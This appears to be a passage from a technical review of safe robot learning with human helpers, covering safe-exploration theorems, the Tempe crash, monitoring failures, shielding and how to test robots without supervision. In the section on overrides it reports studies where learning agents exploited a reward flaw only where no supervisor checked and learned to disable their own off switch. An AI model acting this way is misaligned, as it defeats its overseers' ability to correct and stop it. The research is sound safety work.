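Their first theorem shows that, without further assumptions, any learner whose share of requests for help shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a mentor who never does. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the learner can't use an answer from one section in another. In a run of a million steps with 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. The learner guesses wrongly there about half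 the time, which makes at least 450,000 wrong guesses. In the proof's construction, a wrong guess can carry an average risk of catastrophe as low as 0.000025, but even then the chance of getting through the run safely is only about one in 77,000.

The second theorem is positive and needs two assumptions. The mentor's way of acting must be simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes. And what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

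|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

The constant L measures how quickly advice from one situation becomes unreliable in another. Under these assumptions, a simple procedure meets both goals. The learner usually follows its current best guess at the mentor's policy and occasionally asks a question to improve that guess. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already recommended the action the learner plans to take in a situation within a distance ε of the present one. Learning limits the number of wrong actions, and the distance rule limits the extra risk of each to L × ε.

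A learner could satisfy this theorem and still be useless, for example by copying a mentor who stands still. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to reward, in environments where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the learner. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Trying one could leave the learner stuck with low reward, but asking a good mentor once would tell it which to choose. The paper proves that as runs get longer, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's and, as before, the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

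That share falls extremely slowly when the robot has many inputs. With n numbers describing the state, and leaving out constant factors, the bound on it is

T^(−1/(2n+2))

For two inputs and a million steps, this gives 10 per cent. For Robobo's 14 inputs, it gives 63 per cent, and reaching 10 per cent would take 10³⁰ steps. At 0.4 s per step, that is about a trillion times the age of the universe. These are worst-case upper limits, so a real robot might need far fewer requests, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with demonstrations could improve the bounds significantly, because the learner would not have to learn everything by asking.

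The theory also assumes that the learner can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which the CoinRun agent could not do. It assumes that the learner observes the full state. If the helper can see a staircase that the robot's sensors miss, the robot may treat the top of the stairs as a familiar stretch of floor and not ask for help.

The mentor in these theorems has a fixed policy and answers every request before the robot acts, but real helpers get tired, change their minds and sometimes arrive late. The theorems guarantee only that the robot will do almost as well as its mentor, who need not be perfect. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the application. An earlier result by Kosoy, which they describe, allows the learner to earn more reward than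 its mentor. It requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, and it applies only when the number of possible states is finite.

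## Adding safeguards beyond a single helper

Even a helper who watches every step will sometimes miss a danger. Suppose a robot gets into 200 dangerous situations during training, and the helper catches each one with a probability of 99 per cent. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance of getting through training without an accident is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

This helper misses two dangers on average. To give a 90 per cent chance of a run without accidents, they could miss no more than about one danger in 1,900, and nobody can be expected to be that reliable.

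A second helper who is just as good and errs independently would make a large difference. Both would miss the same danger only once in 10,000 times, so the chance of an accident-free run would rise to 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98. But two people who watch the same picture will probably miss some of the same things, such as a glass door or a hazard outside the camera's view. If c is the share of one helper's misses that the other also misses, then

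chance of no accident = (1 − 0.01c)²⁰⁰

| Share of misses in common | Chance of no accident |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent helpers) | 98% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 100% | 13% |

A less accurate safeguard can therefore prevent more accidents than a more accurate one if it fails independently of the helper. An independent sensor that catches 90 per cent of dangers gives an 82 per cent chance of no accident, compared with 37 per cent for a second helper who catches 99 per cent but misses half of the dangers the first helper misses.

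### Attention during a long watch

The helper's 99 per cent is also unlikely to stay constant. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarises research on automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less carefully than it requires, typically because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation accidents. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to pay less attention to more reliable machines. Complacency is lower in simple tasks.

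This means that as the robot improves, the helper may miss a larger share of the remaining dangerous situations, which would offset part of the safety gain. As an invented example, suppose the robot gets into 200 dangerous situations in the first half of training and 20 in the second, while the helper's miss rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The expected number of accidents is then two in each half. A team that counts only the robot's mistakes would not notice the change in the helper.

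### The Tempe crash

The NTSB's summary is part of its investigation of a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency.

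She had completed at least three weeks of training, supervised the car on this route 73 times and received a performance award. On the night of the crash, a camera inside the car recorded her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 s without a break. She had put her phone there, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log shows no interaction at that time. She looked down about 6 s before the impact, looked up about 1 s before and began to steer 0.02 s before.

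The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Applying the time condition leads to a similar conclusion. When the car came out of a curve, it was travelling at 20 m/s, about 74 m from the point of impact. Braking at 9 m/s², which the road surface allowed, takes about 22 m, so the operator had roughly 2.6 s to notice the woman and start braking. (The NTSB gives a more cautious 1.9 s, apparently because it subtracts the full stopping time from the time to impact.) Drivers in the takeover research needed 2.72 s on average, although many were busy with something else. An attentive operator might therefore have had little time to spare, but even late braking would have reduced the impact speed.

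The automated system did no better. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, but Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It identified the emergency only 1.2 s before the impact.

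Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking by one second to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not signal to her that it had begun. An alarm sounded 0.2 s before the impact. By then even the hardest braking the system allowed could not prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the car to slow only gradually in such cases.

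The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors and came from the manufacturer, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

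Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators, a driver and a passenger who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second operator, which allowed it to run more test cars, and gave the driver a tablet to make recording events easier. The NTSB found that the change gave the driver more to do and removed a second person who could spot hazards and remind the driver of their duties.

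Supervisors could have checked the recordings from inside the car but rarely did. When they did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the company's phone rule, so the company had evidence of the problem before the crash.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it brought back the second operator, lowered the top speed from 45 to 25 mph, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Changing the frequency of Uber's radars had solved the interference, so the earlier choice between the two systems had been avoidable.

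A robot in training differs from this car, which was running a fixed version of its software and had no reason to try random actions. Early in training, a robot may make a mistake every few minutes, which keeps the helper busy. Towards the end, when the robot rarely needs help, the helper's situation is more like the one in Tempe. The helper's experience is also a less reliable guide, because the policy keeps changing and the robot may mishandle a situation it managed well an hour ago. But a laboratory can keep bystanders out, whereas Uber could not control who crossed the road. A laboratory can also run its robot slowly and usually stop it without causing another accident.

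### A second person

Experiments on shared monitoring suggest that bringing back the second operator may help less than it seems. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, compared people who shared the monitoring of an automated system with people who did not. Those who shared it checked the system significantly less often and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone.

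The effect can cancel the benefit of the second person. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who worked together and did not expect individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even the partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a person working alone finds a share d of the failures, and each member of a pair finds only 0.75d. If their misses are independent, the pair finds

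1 − (1 − 0.75d)²

This equals d when d is about 0.89, so two helpers who slacken this much do better than one only if that one would catch fewer than 89 per cent of the failures alone. Two helpers who would each catch 99 per cent alone would each catch about 74 per cent when working together, and 93 per cent between them. People guarding a bystander from injury may well slacken by less than the 25 per cent seen in a laboratory task.

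Individual feedback helped in both experiments. In the earlier one, people who expected to hear how they had performed showed less of the effect. In Cymek's, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person alone. A robotics team can provide such feedback cheaply by giving each helper their own button, logging who pressed and when, staging harmless hazards from time to time, and telling each person what they missed. Uber had the recordings for this kind of feedback but seldom used them.

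How carefully people check also depends on how reliable their partner is. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier research found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and some people worked harder when their partner was poor. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) describes an experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects. A person backing up a skilled helper may therefore become less attentive.

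Giving the two people different jobs should reduce this problem. One could steer the robot and watch its task, while the other watches for people approaching and has only a stop button. They would be less likely to miss things at the same time, and neither could assume that the other was doing the same work. However, only one person would then be watching for some dangers, so both should watch for the worst ones, preferably from different positions.

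### When helpers teach different lessons

A second helper can also give the robot conflicting lessons if the two helpers prefer different routes, as with the post in the robot's path. Gu and colleagues list balancing the demands of people with different values as an open problem in safe robot learning. The joystick study had only one helper, so it did not face this problem.

Helpers can conflict even if they would steer in the same way. Suppose Anna takes over whenever the robot comes within 1 m of the stairwell, while Ben waits until it is 30 cm away. There is a green box 50 cm from the edge. The program gives the robot a reward of 2 for reaching the box and −1 for causing a takeover. On Anna's shifts, driving towards the box earns −1, because she stops the robot before it gets there. On Ben's shifts it earns 2. If they work equal hours and the robot cannot tell who is watching, the critic's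 estimate is

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5

Staying away earns 0, so the robot learns to approach the stairs. With Anna as the only helper, it would have learned not to. Because Ben is lenient, Anna now has to stop the robot again and again, and she might fail to stop it on any approach.

The helpers should agree in advance where they will step in, and tape on the floor is a good way to mark the line. The log should record who was on duty, because a large difference between two people's intervention rates may mean they apply different standards. If the second person has only a stop button, the robot has no conflicting steering commands to copy.

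### One person watching several robots

Uber removed the second operator partly so that it could run more cars. A robotics team that had one person supervise several robots would reduce supervision even further. A helper who divides their attention equally among four robots looks away from each of them 75 per cent of the time, whereas the Tempe operator looked away from the road for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

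Suppose the helper looks at four screens in turn, for 2 s each. A danger that appears just after they look away goes unseen for 6 s. In the earlier braking example, a robot moving at 0.25 m/s stopped 24 cm short of the obstacle, which leaves about 1 s to spare. The helper can prevent the collision only if the danger appears while they are looking at that screen or in the last second before they return to it. That is about 3 s out of every 8, so the robot would hit the obstacle in more than 60 per cent of cases unless something else alerted the helper.

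The helper may also be busy steering another robot. If each robot needs a person for a share u of the time, and requests rarely overlap, the helper is busy with one of the others for about (n − 1)u of the time, where n is the number of robots. The training methods in the previous section give very different values for four robots:

| Share of steps under human control | Result with four robots |
|---|---|
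| 34.3% (HIL-SERL) | Together they need more than one full-time helper |
| 14.6% (HIL-SERL with automatic recovery) | Helper busy elsewhere 44% of the time |
| 0.77% (*UniIntervene++*) | Helper busy elsewhere about 2.3% of the time |

Even 2.3 per cent is higher than the 1 per cent miss rate of the single helper at the start of this section, and it leaves out the time spent looking at other screens. Dangers also become more frequent. If the four robots share what they learn, they may not meet many more dangers in total before they master the task, but the dangers will come up to four times as often.

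One person can reasonably look after several robots when the worst outcome is wasted time, as when an arm stalls until someone resets it. A robot that could hurt someone needs its own helper or a safeguard that works when nobody is watching.

### Programs that check each action

Such a safeguard can be a program that calculates whether an action is safe before the robot carries it out. The program uses a model of how the robot moves and where people or obstacles might be and, unlike the learned Blocker, does not need examples of a person's decisions. Gu and colleagues distinguish three ways such a program can act. It can offer the policy only safe actions, replace an unsafe action with a safe one, or move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

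Thumm and Althoff, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a program of the second kind for a six-jointed arm on a table where a person is working. It uses the failsafe paths described earlier. The policy chooses a new target position every 200 ms, and the safety program checks the movement every 4 ms. The movement passes only if the space that the arm could sweep through before it stops does not overlap with the space that the person could reach in the same time if no joint of their body moves faster than 2 m/s.

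The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. It makes each new movement only if it will still be able to stop safely afterwards, so it always has a safe way to stop.

The settings in the paper show how much space this requires. A joint can turn at up to 2 rad/s, and in an emergency the program lets it brake at 10 rad/s², with the braking itself building up at 400 rad/s³. The stopping time from full speed is

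2/10 + 10/400 = 0.225 s

A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 45 cm in that time, so the arm has to start braking when the hand is still about 45 cm, plus the measurement error, from the space the arm would sweep through. With the gentler limits the arm uses for ordinary movements, stopping would take 1.13 s and the distance would be almost 2.3 m. Frequent checks also shorten the distance. If the program checked only once per 200 ms action, it would have to allow for another 40 cm of hand movement.

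Thumm and Althoff tested the program in simulation, using a recording of a real person who walks to a table and works with a wrench. In one experiment, the arm had to reach randomly chosen positions. Without the safety program, it hit the person in roughly 1,200 of 6,000 training episodes, or about 20 per cent. With the program, there were no collisions while the arm was moving. Both versions ended up reaching the target in about 65 per cent of episodes, although the arm without the program learned slightly faster.

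In a second experiment, the person blocked the shortest path to the target. The unprotected arm hit them in almost every episode during the first half of training and never learned to reach the target. Each collision ended the episode, so the arm rarely got to explore beyond the person. Protection made it possible for the arm to learn to go around them.

A policy trained with this protection still needs it after training. The policy learns that coming too close to a person wastes time, because the arm stops and every step before it reaches the target subtracts a point. It does not learn what happens when nothing stops the arm, so Thumm and Althoff intend the program to stay on after training.

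### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is only that the arm will have stopped before anyone touches it, so a person can still walk into the stationary arm. This happened in about 10 per cent of episodes in the first experiment. Such contact is harmless if the gripper is empty, but perhaps not if it holds a knife.

A rule that the robot must not touch a person while moving also prevents tasks that require such contact. For handing over objects, Thumm and colleagues provide another mode, which slows the robot to 5 mm/s before it can touch a person. They describe contact at this speed as painless. This seems right for a smooth gripper, but a blade or a hot pan can injure someone even at that speed.

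The guarantee also assumes that the sensors measure the positions of the person's joints within a known error and that the arm follows its planned path exactly, although Thumm and Althoff point to an extension that allows small deviations. If a box hides one of the person's arms from the camera, the calculation omits the space that arm could reach. The speed limit of 2 m/s comes from an international safety standard, but anything in free fall exceeds it after about 20 cm, so a person who trips may reach the robot sooner than the program calculates.

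The Tempe car shows the risk of making narrower assumptions about people. Its program predicted the woman's path from the label it had given her, and the label was wrong. Thumm and Althoff's program allows for movement in every direction instead of predicting where a person is going, so it needs only to detect the person and measure their position.

This approach is practical for a slow robot in a laboratory but would be hard to use on a road. A car at 45 mph needs about 2 s to stop, and in that time a person moving at 2 m/s covers about 4 m. The car would therefore have to brake for everyone within 4 m of its path, including people waiting on the pavement.

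The calculation does not cover other dangers. An arm could pour water over a laptop while keeping a safe distance from everyone in the room. A person would notice that, and might also notice a fraying cable, a smell of burning or a child about to open the door. Fixed obstacles need a separate check. Thumm and colleagues test each proposed action for collisions with the surroundings and with the robot's own body, and if it fails, they draw random actions until they find a safe one. But this check covers only obstacles that somebody has entered into the model, so it would miss a chair that a visitor had left there.

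A reliable automatic check may also make the helper less attentive. *Lean back or lean in?* tested this with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half were told that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. The marks were correct for the first 240 pictures, but the robot missed five defects in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, while those working alone found 4.2.

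Both groups examined almost all of each board and reported a high level of effort. The researchers suggest that those working after the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention. So cameras that monitor where a helper is looking, such as those Uber installed after the crash, can detect someone watching a phone but not someone whose mind has wandered.

The robot and the people checking after it still let only about 1.8 per cent of defects through. The robot missed five defects, 5.2 per cent of the total, and the people after it missed 34 per cent of those five. People working alone missed 16 per cent of the same five. If those five were typical, adding the robot cut misses by almost nine-tenths, even though people became less attentive. If they had stayed as attentive as when working alone, only about 0.8 per cent of defects would have escaped.

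### Dividing the hazards among the safeguards

A team can use these strengths and weaknesses to choose safeguards for each hazard on its list. Physical limits should come first, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. They include barriers, low speeds, a bounded workspace and harmless substitutes for dangerous objects.

If a hazard cannot be removed in this way, the next choice is an automatic check, provided that sensors can measure the hazard and its possible movements are predictable enough to calculate. An automatic check is especially important when the time condition rules out a human response. The helper should handle dangers that require judgement to recognise and develop slowly enough for a person to stop. A second helper is worth adding when a missed danger could injure someone, as long as the second helper has a different view or a separate task and receives individual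 feedback.

| Hazard | Main safeguard | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Open stairwell | Barrier | Sensor that detects the drop and triggers the brakes |
| Slippery ramp with a glass door at the bottom | Close off the ramp | Train in a simulator that includes the ramp |
| Arm strikes the table or its own base | Automatic collision check | Limit on contact force |
| Visitor walks into the work area | Fence and a locked door | Second person with a stop button, watching the entrance |
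| Person has to work beside the arm | Automatic check that stops the arm before contact | Low speed, and a helper watching for people the sensors have lost |
| Robot carries a knife or hot liquid | Use a blunt copy or cold water during training | Helper |
| Robot damages something while moving safely | Helper | Cheap or padded objects |
| Hazard that nobody listed | Helper | Second person with a different view |

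Suppose physical limits remove 150 of the 200 dangers from the start of this section. A helper who catches 99 per cent of the remaining 50 has a 61 per cent chance of an accident-free run, up from 13 per cent. If an automatic check also catches 95 per cent of these dangers and fails independently of the helper, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. If the check instead misses half of the dangers that the helper misses, the chance is only 78 per cent.

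It is hard to measure how often two safeguards fail together. A helper who misses 1 per cent of dangers would miss only about three in 300 staged hazards, too few to show how often the automatic check misses the same ones. The team can instead look for causes that could make both fail. If the helper's screen and the automatic check use the same camera, a smear on the lens can make both miss a danger. A shared network link, power supply or computer can also make both fail. Giving the automatic check its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes is likely to improve safety more than making either safeguard slightly more accurate.

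## Testing the robot without the helper

Because safeguards can hide a dangerous policy, a team has to test the robot with nobody there to correct it.

### Why good behaviour may depend on the helper

Suppose a robot can deliver boxes by a short route that earns 10 or a long one that earns 8. On 20 per cent of trips by the short route it slips towards a ledge, and a fall costs 100. If a helper catches it every time and it still earns its 10, the short route is worth 10 and the robot learns to take it. If nobody catches it, the same route is worth

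0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

More supervised training doesn't correct the mistake, because the short route is worth 10 while the helper is there. Without the helper, the short route is the better choice only if the robot slips on fewer than about 1.8 per cent of trips.

Deleting every trip that included a rescue does not solve the problem, because only the trips that earned 10 remain. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to bias what the robot learns. The program could instead give no credit for a rescued trip. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot system, TORL-VLA, in which a success after a takeover does not count in favour of the policy's earlier actions. In the example, though, counting a rescued trip as zero makes the short route worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, which only ties with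 the long one.

A penalty for each rescue works if it is large enough. With a penalty of c, the short route is worth 10 − 0.2c, so the robot changes its route only if c exceeds 10. A penalty of 110 makes the short route worth exactly −12, its value without the helper, because it covers both the fall and the 10 that the robot would have lost. The penalty should therefore reflect the harm that the helper prevented, which is usually much greater than the trouble of stepping in.

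### What the program records about a rescue

The figure of −12 assumes that the robot falls whenever it slips and nobody catches it. Whether it does fall depends partly on what the program stored during training. Suppose the policy proposes to keep driving at the edge and the helper brakes with the joystick. If the program stores the proposed action with the safe result, the critic learns that driving on at the edge is worth 10, and the robot drives on and falls when it is alone.

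If the program stores the helper's braking, the robot may learn to brake for itself. But the records don't include what happens when the robot drives on at the edge. The critic estimates this from driving elsewhere, which is usually safe, so it may still rate driving on above braking.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes the same choice for an automatic filter that corrects a drone's unsafe commands. Off-policy algorithms can store either the action the drone proposed or the filter's correction. On-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own actions, have to store the proposed action, so the drone in effect learns to fly with the filter always on and may perform badly without it.

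If the helper catches the robot with a tether, the robot could not have produced the rescue by any action of its own. The learning algorithm treats the tether as part of the environment.

### How learning rules treat overrides

Overrides can also make a good choice look bad. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns an average of only 0.5 per job, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go out.

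They call a robot safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. To make this possible, they treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy and not as an event in its surroundings. In state s, the robot chooses its action from the mixture

θI(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θI(s)) × own policy

Here I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

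Whether the robot learns to ignore the interruptions depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Each rule moves the value of the last action towards the reward plus the discounted value of a next action, but the rules choose that next action differently:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value.
- Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually carries out, even if the helper chose it.
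- Safe Sarsa, a variant that Orseau and Armstrong introduced, uses an action that the robot's own policy would have chosen.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not, because its estimates include the helper's future actions.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to any kind of override. The standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward and a discount factor. A modified-action Markov decision process adds one function:

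P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the robot carries out action a in state s when its policy is π

Without overrides, P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the policy π gives to action a in state s. If a helper always brakes at the ledge, P_A(brake | π, ledge) = 1 for every policy π. P_A can depend on the whole policy, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting the robot act.

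Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on a small task with such a supervisor. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it can earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the reward. When the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor ends the real attempt and the agent loses 3 points. The results were the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm.

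| Algorithm | What Langlois and Everitt prove | What they observed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | It learns the best policy for a world without overrides | Chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor stopped it |
| Virtual Sarsa (the same update as Safe Sarsa) | The same, if its policy comes to choose the highest-valued actions | The same |
| Empirical Sarsa (uses the executed action) | If a solution exists, it learns to allow for later overrides but not for an override of its present action | Stayed in the simulation, where nobody intervened, and exploited the flaw |
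| Evolution strategies (vary whole policies and keep those that earn most) | No proof that the algorithm settles on a solution | Behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality |

Langlois and Everitt show by example that Empirical Sarsa does not always have a solution. For evolution strategies, they prove only that a policy with the highest possible reward must take the overrides into account. The algorithm found such a policy in this test, but it can get stuck on a worse one.

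Ignoring overrides can also be a disadvantage. In another test, the agent could take a small reward that made most of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa took the reward because they treated the random actions as overrides that would not happen again. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it, but in a third test they learned to disable their own off switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

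### The condition that a careful helper breaks

The proofs for Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa require the robot to carry out every action in every state infinitely often. A helper who always brakes at the ledge makes this impossible, because the robot never drives on from there.

Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge that interrupting every time can prevent the robot from finding the best policy. Their proofs therefore let the helper fail to interrupt at first and approach certainty gradually. One schedule that meets the condition is

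θ = 1 − c/√n

where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the interruption would still fail in 1 per cent of cases after 10,000 visits to the ledge. By then it would have failed about 200 times in total. A smaller c lowers the number, but the total still grows without limit. This may be acceptable in a video game, but a helper guarding a staircase can't let even one fall happen. A team that never allows the dangerous action cannot rely on these theorems to predict what the robot will do alone.

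The theorems also assume a finite number of states, with a separate value stored for every action in each state. The robots in the earlier sections use neural networks, which also estimate values for situations that did not occur in training. Their critics usually take the next action from the current policy, as Virtual Sarsa does, so they have some tendency to ignore overrides. The proofs do not show how strong that tendency is after an hour of training on a real robot.

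### What happens when the protection goes

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a direct test in a computer game in which two snakes compete. The researchers trained some agents with a shield, a program that blocks dangerous moves, and one without. The shielded agents earned more reward during training. The researchers then tested all the agents without a shield, and the one that had trained without it did best. Some of the shielded agents had received a penalty of 100 for every blocked move, so even a large penalty did not make up for their lack of experience with dangerous moves.

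One remedy is to remove the protection gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that agents depend too much on a shield when it is switched off suddenly. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so the agent increasingly experiences the results of its mistakes. With a physical robot, this means letting some mistakes happen, so it is suitable only in a simulator or with a harmless copy of the hazard.

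The other remedy is to keep the protection after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies with an automatic safety filter and leaves the same filter on afterwards, so the policies learn to avoid actions that it would correct. This is a good solution when the protection is automatic, but having a person watch the robot forever would defeat much of the purpose of training it.

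### A test procedure

The aim is to remove everything the helper did for the robot without exposing anyone to harm.

1. Before the test, write down what counts as a failure and how many episodes to run. Ask someone other than the author of these criteria to score them.
2. Freeze the policy, since the Pong agent kept returning to forbidden moves while it was still learning. Use the same control rate and the same amount of randomness as in normal use.
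3. Disconnect the joystick and switch off any program that will not be present later. Keep the helper out of the robot's camera view.
4. Keep physical protection, such as foam below the ledge, a slack tether or an independent brake. If the protection has to act, end the episode and count it as a failure.
5. Cover every starting condition, including the places where the helper used to take over and those the helper kept the robot away from.
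6. Test a copy that trained for the same time without help, as in the joystick study. Mix the two policies' episodes so that the scorer does not know which one is driving.
7. Count attempted hazards as well as completed ones.

Keeping the helper out of view prevents the robot from using their presence as a cue. The evolution strategy behaved well only where the supervisor was checking, and a robot that can see its helper might also learn to behave differently when nobody is there. No one appears to have shown this with a joystick helper, but the precaution is easy to take.

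The team needs to define an attempted hazard exactly. For the ledge, it could count an attempt whenever the robot is closer to the edge than its braking distance, which is 12.5 cm in the earlier braking example. If an independent brake acts in six of 100 episodes and the robot never falls, the robot gets a perfect score when the team counts only falls, but counting attempts shows that it would have gone over the edge about six times without the brake. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues similarly measure a safety filter's corrections, because these reveal unsafe commands before anything goes wrong and their size shows how unsafe the commands were.

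If an automatic safeguard will stay on in normal use, it should also stay on for the main test, with the same settings. How often it acts still matters, because it could fail each time.

If the helped and unhelped copies make the same number of dangerous attempts, the helper prevented accidents but did not make the policy safer. If the helped copy makes more, it has probably come to depend on the rescues. The unhelped copy will make mistakes during training, so it has to train in a simulator or beside a harmless stand-in for the hazard.

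Testers need to count hazards separately, because a good task score does not mean the robot is safe. In an experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward while crossing ground with lava on it, but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

### Two studies that test the policy alone

In *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023), the robot and its human operator together completed every task, so the researchers measured the policy's success separately. For each real-world task, they gave five saved versions of the policy five trials each, then tested the best one in 32 new trials.

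The new trials matter because the best of several scores is partly luck. If five versions each succeed 90 per cent of the time and each has 20 trials, there is a 48 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. In their simulated experiments, Liu and colleagues averaged the three best-scoring versions from each training run, which probably makes the results look slightly too good.

In *Training in Deployment*, Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Gu and colleagues who reviewed safe robot learning, trained a two-armed robot with human takeovers. They then tested each policy without human help in 20 attempts, always from the same set of starting positions. In one task, the robot had to pick up a screwdriver bit and insert it in a holder. The human controlled only 3.69 per cent of the steps in the recorded training episodes, though those steps were evidently important.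 The recordings left out episodes that failed despite the help, so this figure does not describe the whole session. Without help, the final policy achieved 80 per cent of the possible progress. Since the task had two stages, at least four of the 20 attempts must have failed.

### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

A team may be tempted to skip these tests if the helper has almost stopped intervening. But the number of takeovers depends on the person as well as the robot:

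takeovers = dangerous moments × share in which the helper steps in + unnecessary takeovers

Suppose the robot gets into 40 dangerous moments an hour and the helper catches 95 per cent of them, with no unnecessary takeovers. The helper then takes over 38 times an hour. A month later, the helper takes over only 19 times an hour. If takeovers last as long as before, the intervention rate has halved. The robot may have improved to 20 dangerous moments an hour, with the helper still catching 95 per cent, or it may be as dangerous as before, with a tired helper who catches only 47.5 per cent. The helper misses one dangerous moment an hour in the first case and 21 in the second.

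*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls too much trust in the robot "over-trust". The research on complacency in the previous section suggests that over-trust can have the same effect as tiredness. The rate may also fall because the helper now makes each correction faster, the starting positions have become easier, or the robot has moved to places the helper can't see well.

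Helpers can also become quicker to step in. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, some novices at first waited for obvious trouble but later stepped in as soon as the robot seemed inefficient. With such helpers, the intervention rate could rise even as the robot improved. *Q-OIL* found that people mostly step in when progress stalls, so the rate may reflect how slow the robot is more than how dangerous it is.

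Gu, Wei and colleagues saw their intervention rate fall during training, but they say that the rate does not measure how well the robot works alone, and that its fall is not enough to show that the robot had learned. Liu and colleagues also saw the rate fall, but they measured the policy's success separately and found that it rose. They still caution that each task had only one operator, whose skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk could have affected the results.

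The intervention rate can also be misleading because of how it is calculated. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines it as the share of intervention steps in each episode, averaged across episodes. If a helper controls 50 of 100 steps in one episode and none of 900 in another, the average is 25 per cent, although the helper controlled only 5 per cent of all steps. Researchers should therefore state which calculation they used and also give the number of takeovers.

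### Telling a better robot from a less attentive helper

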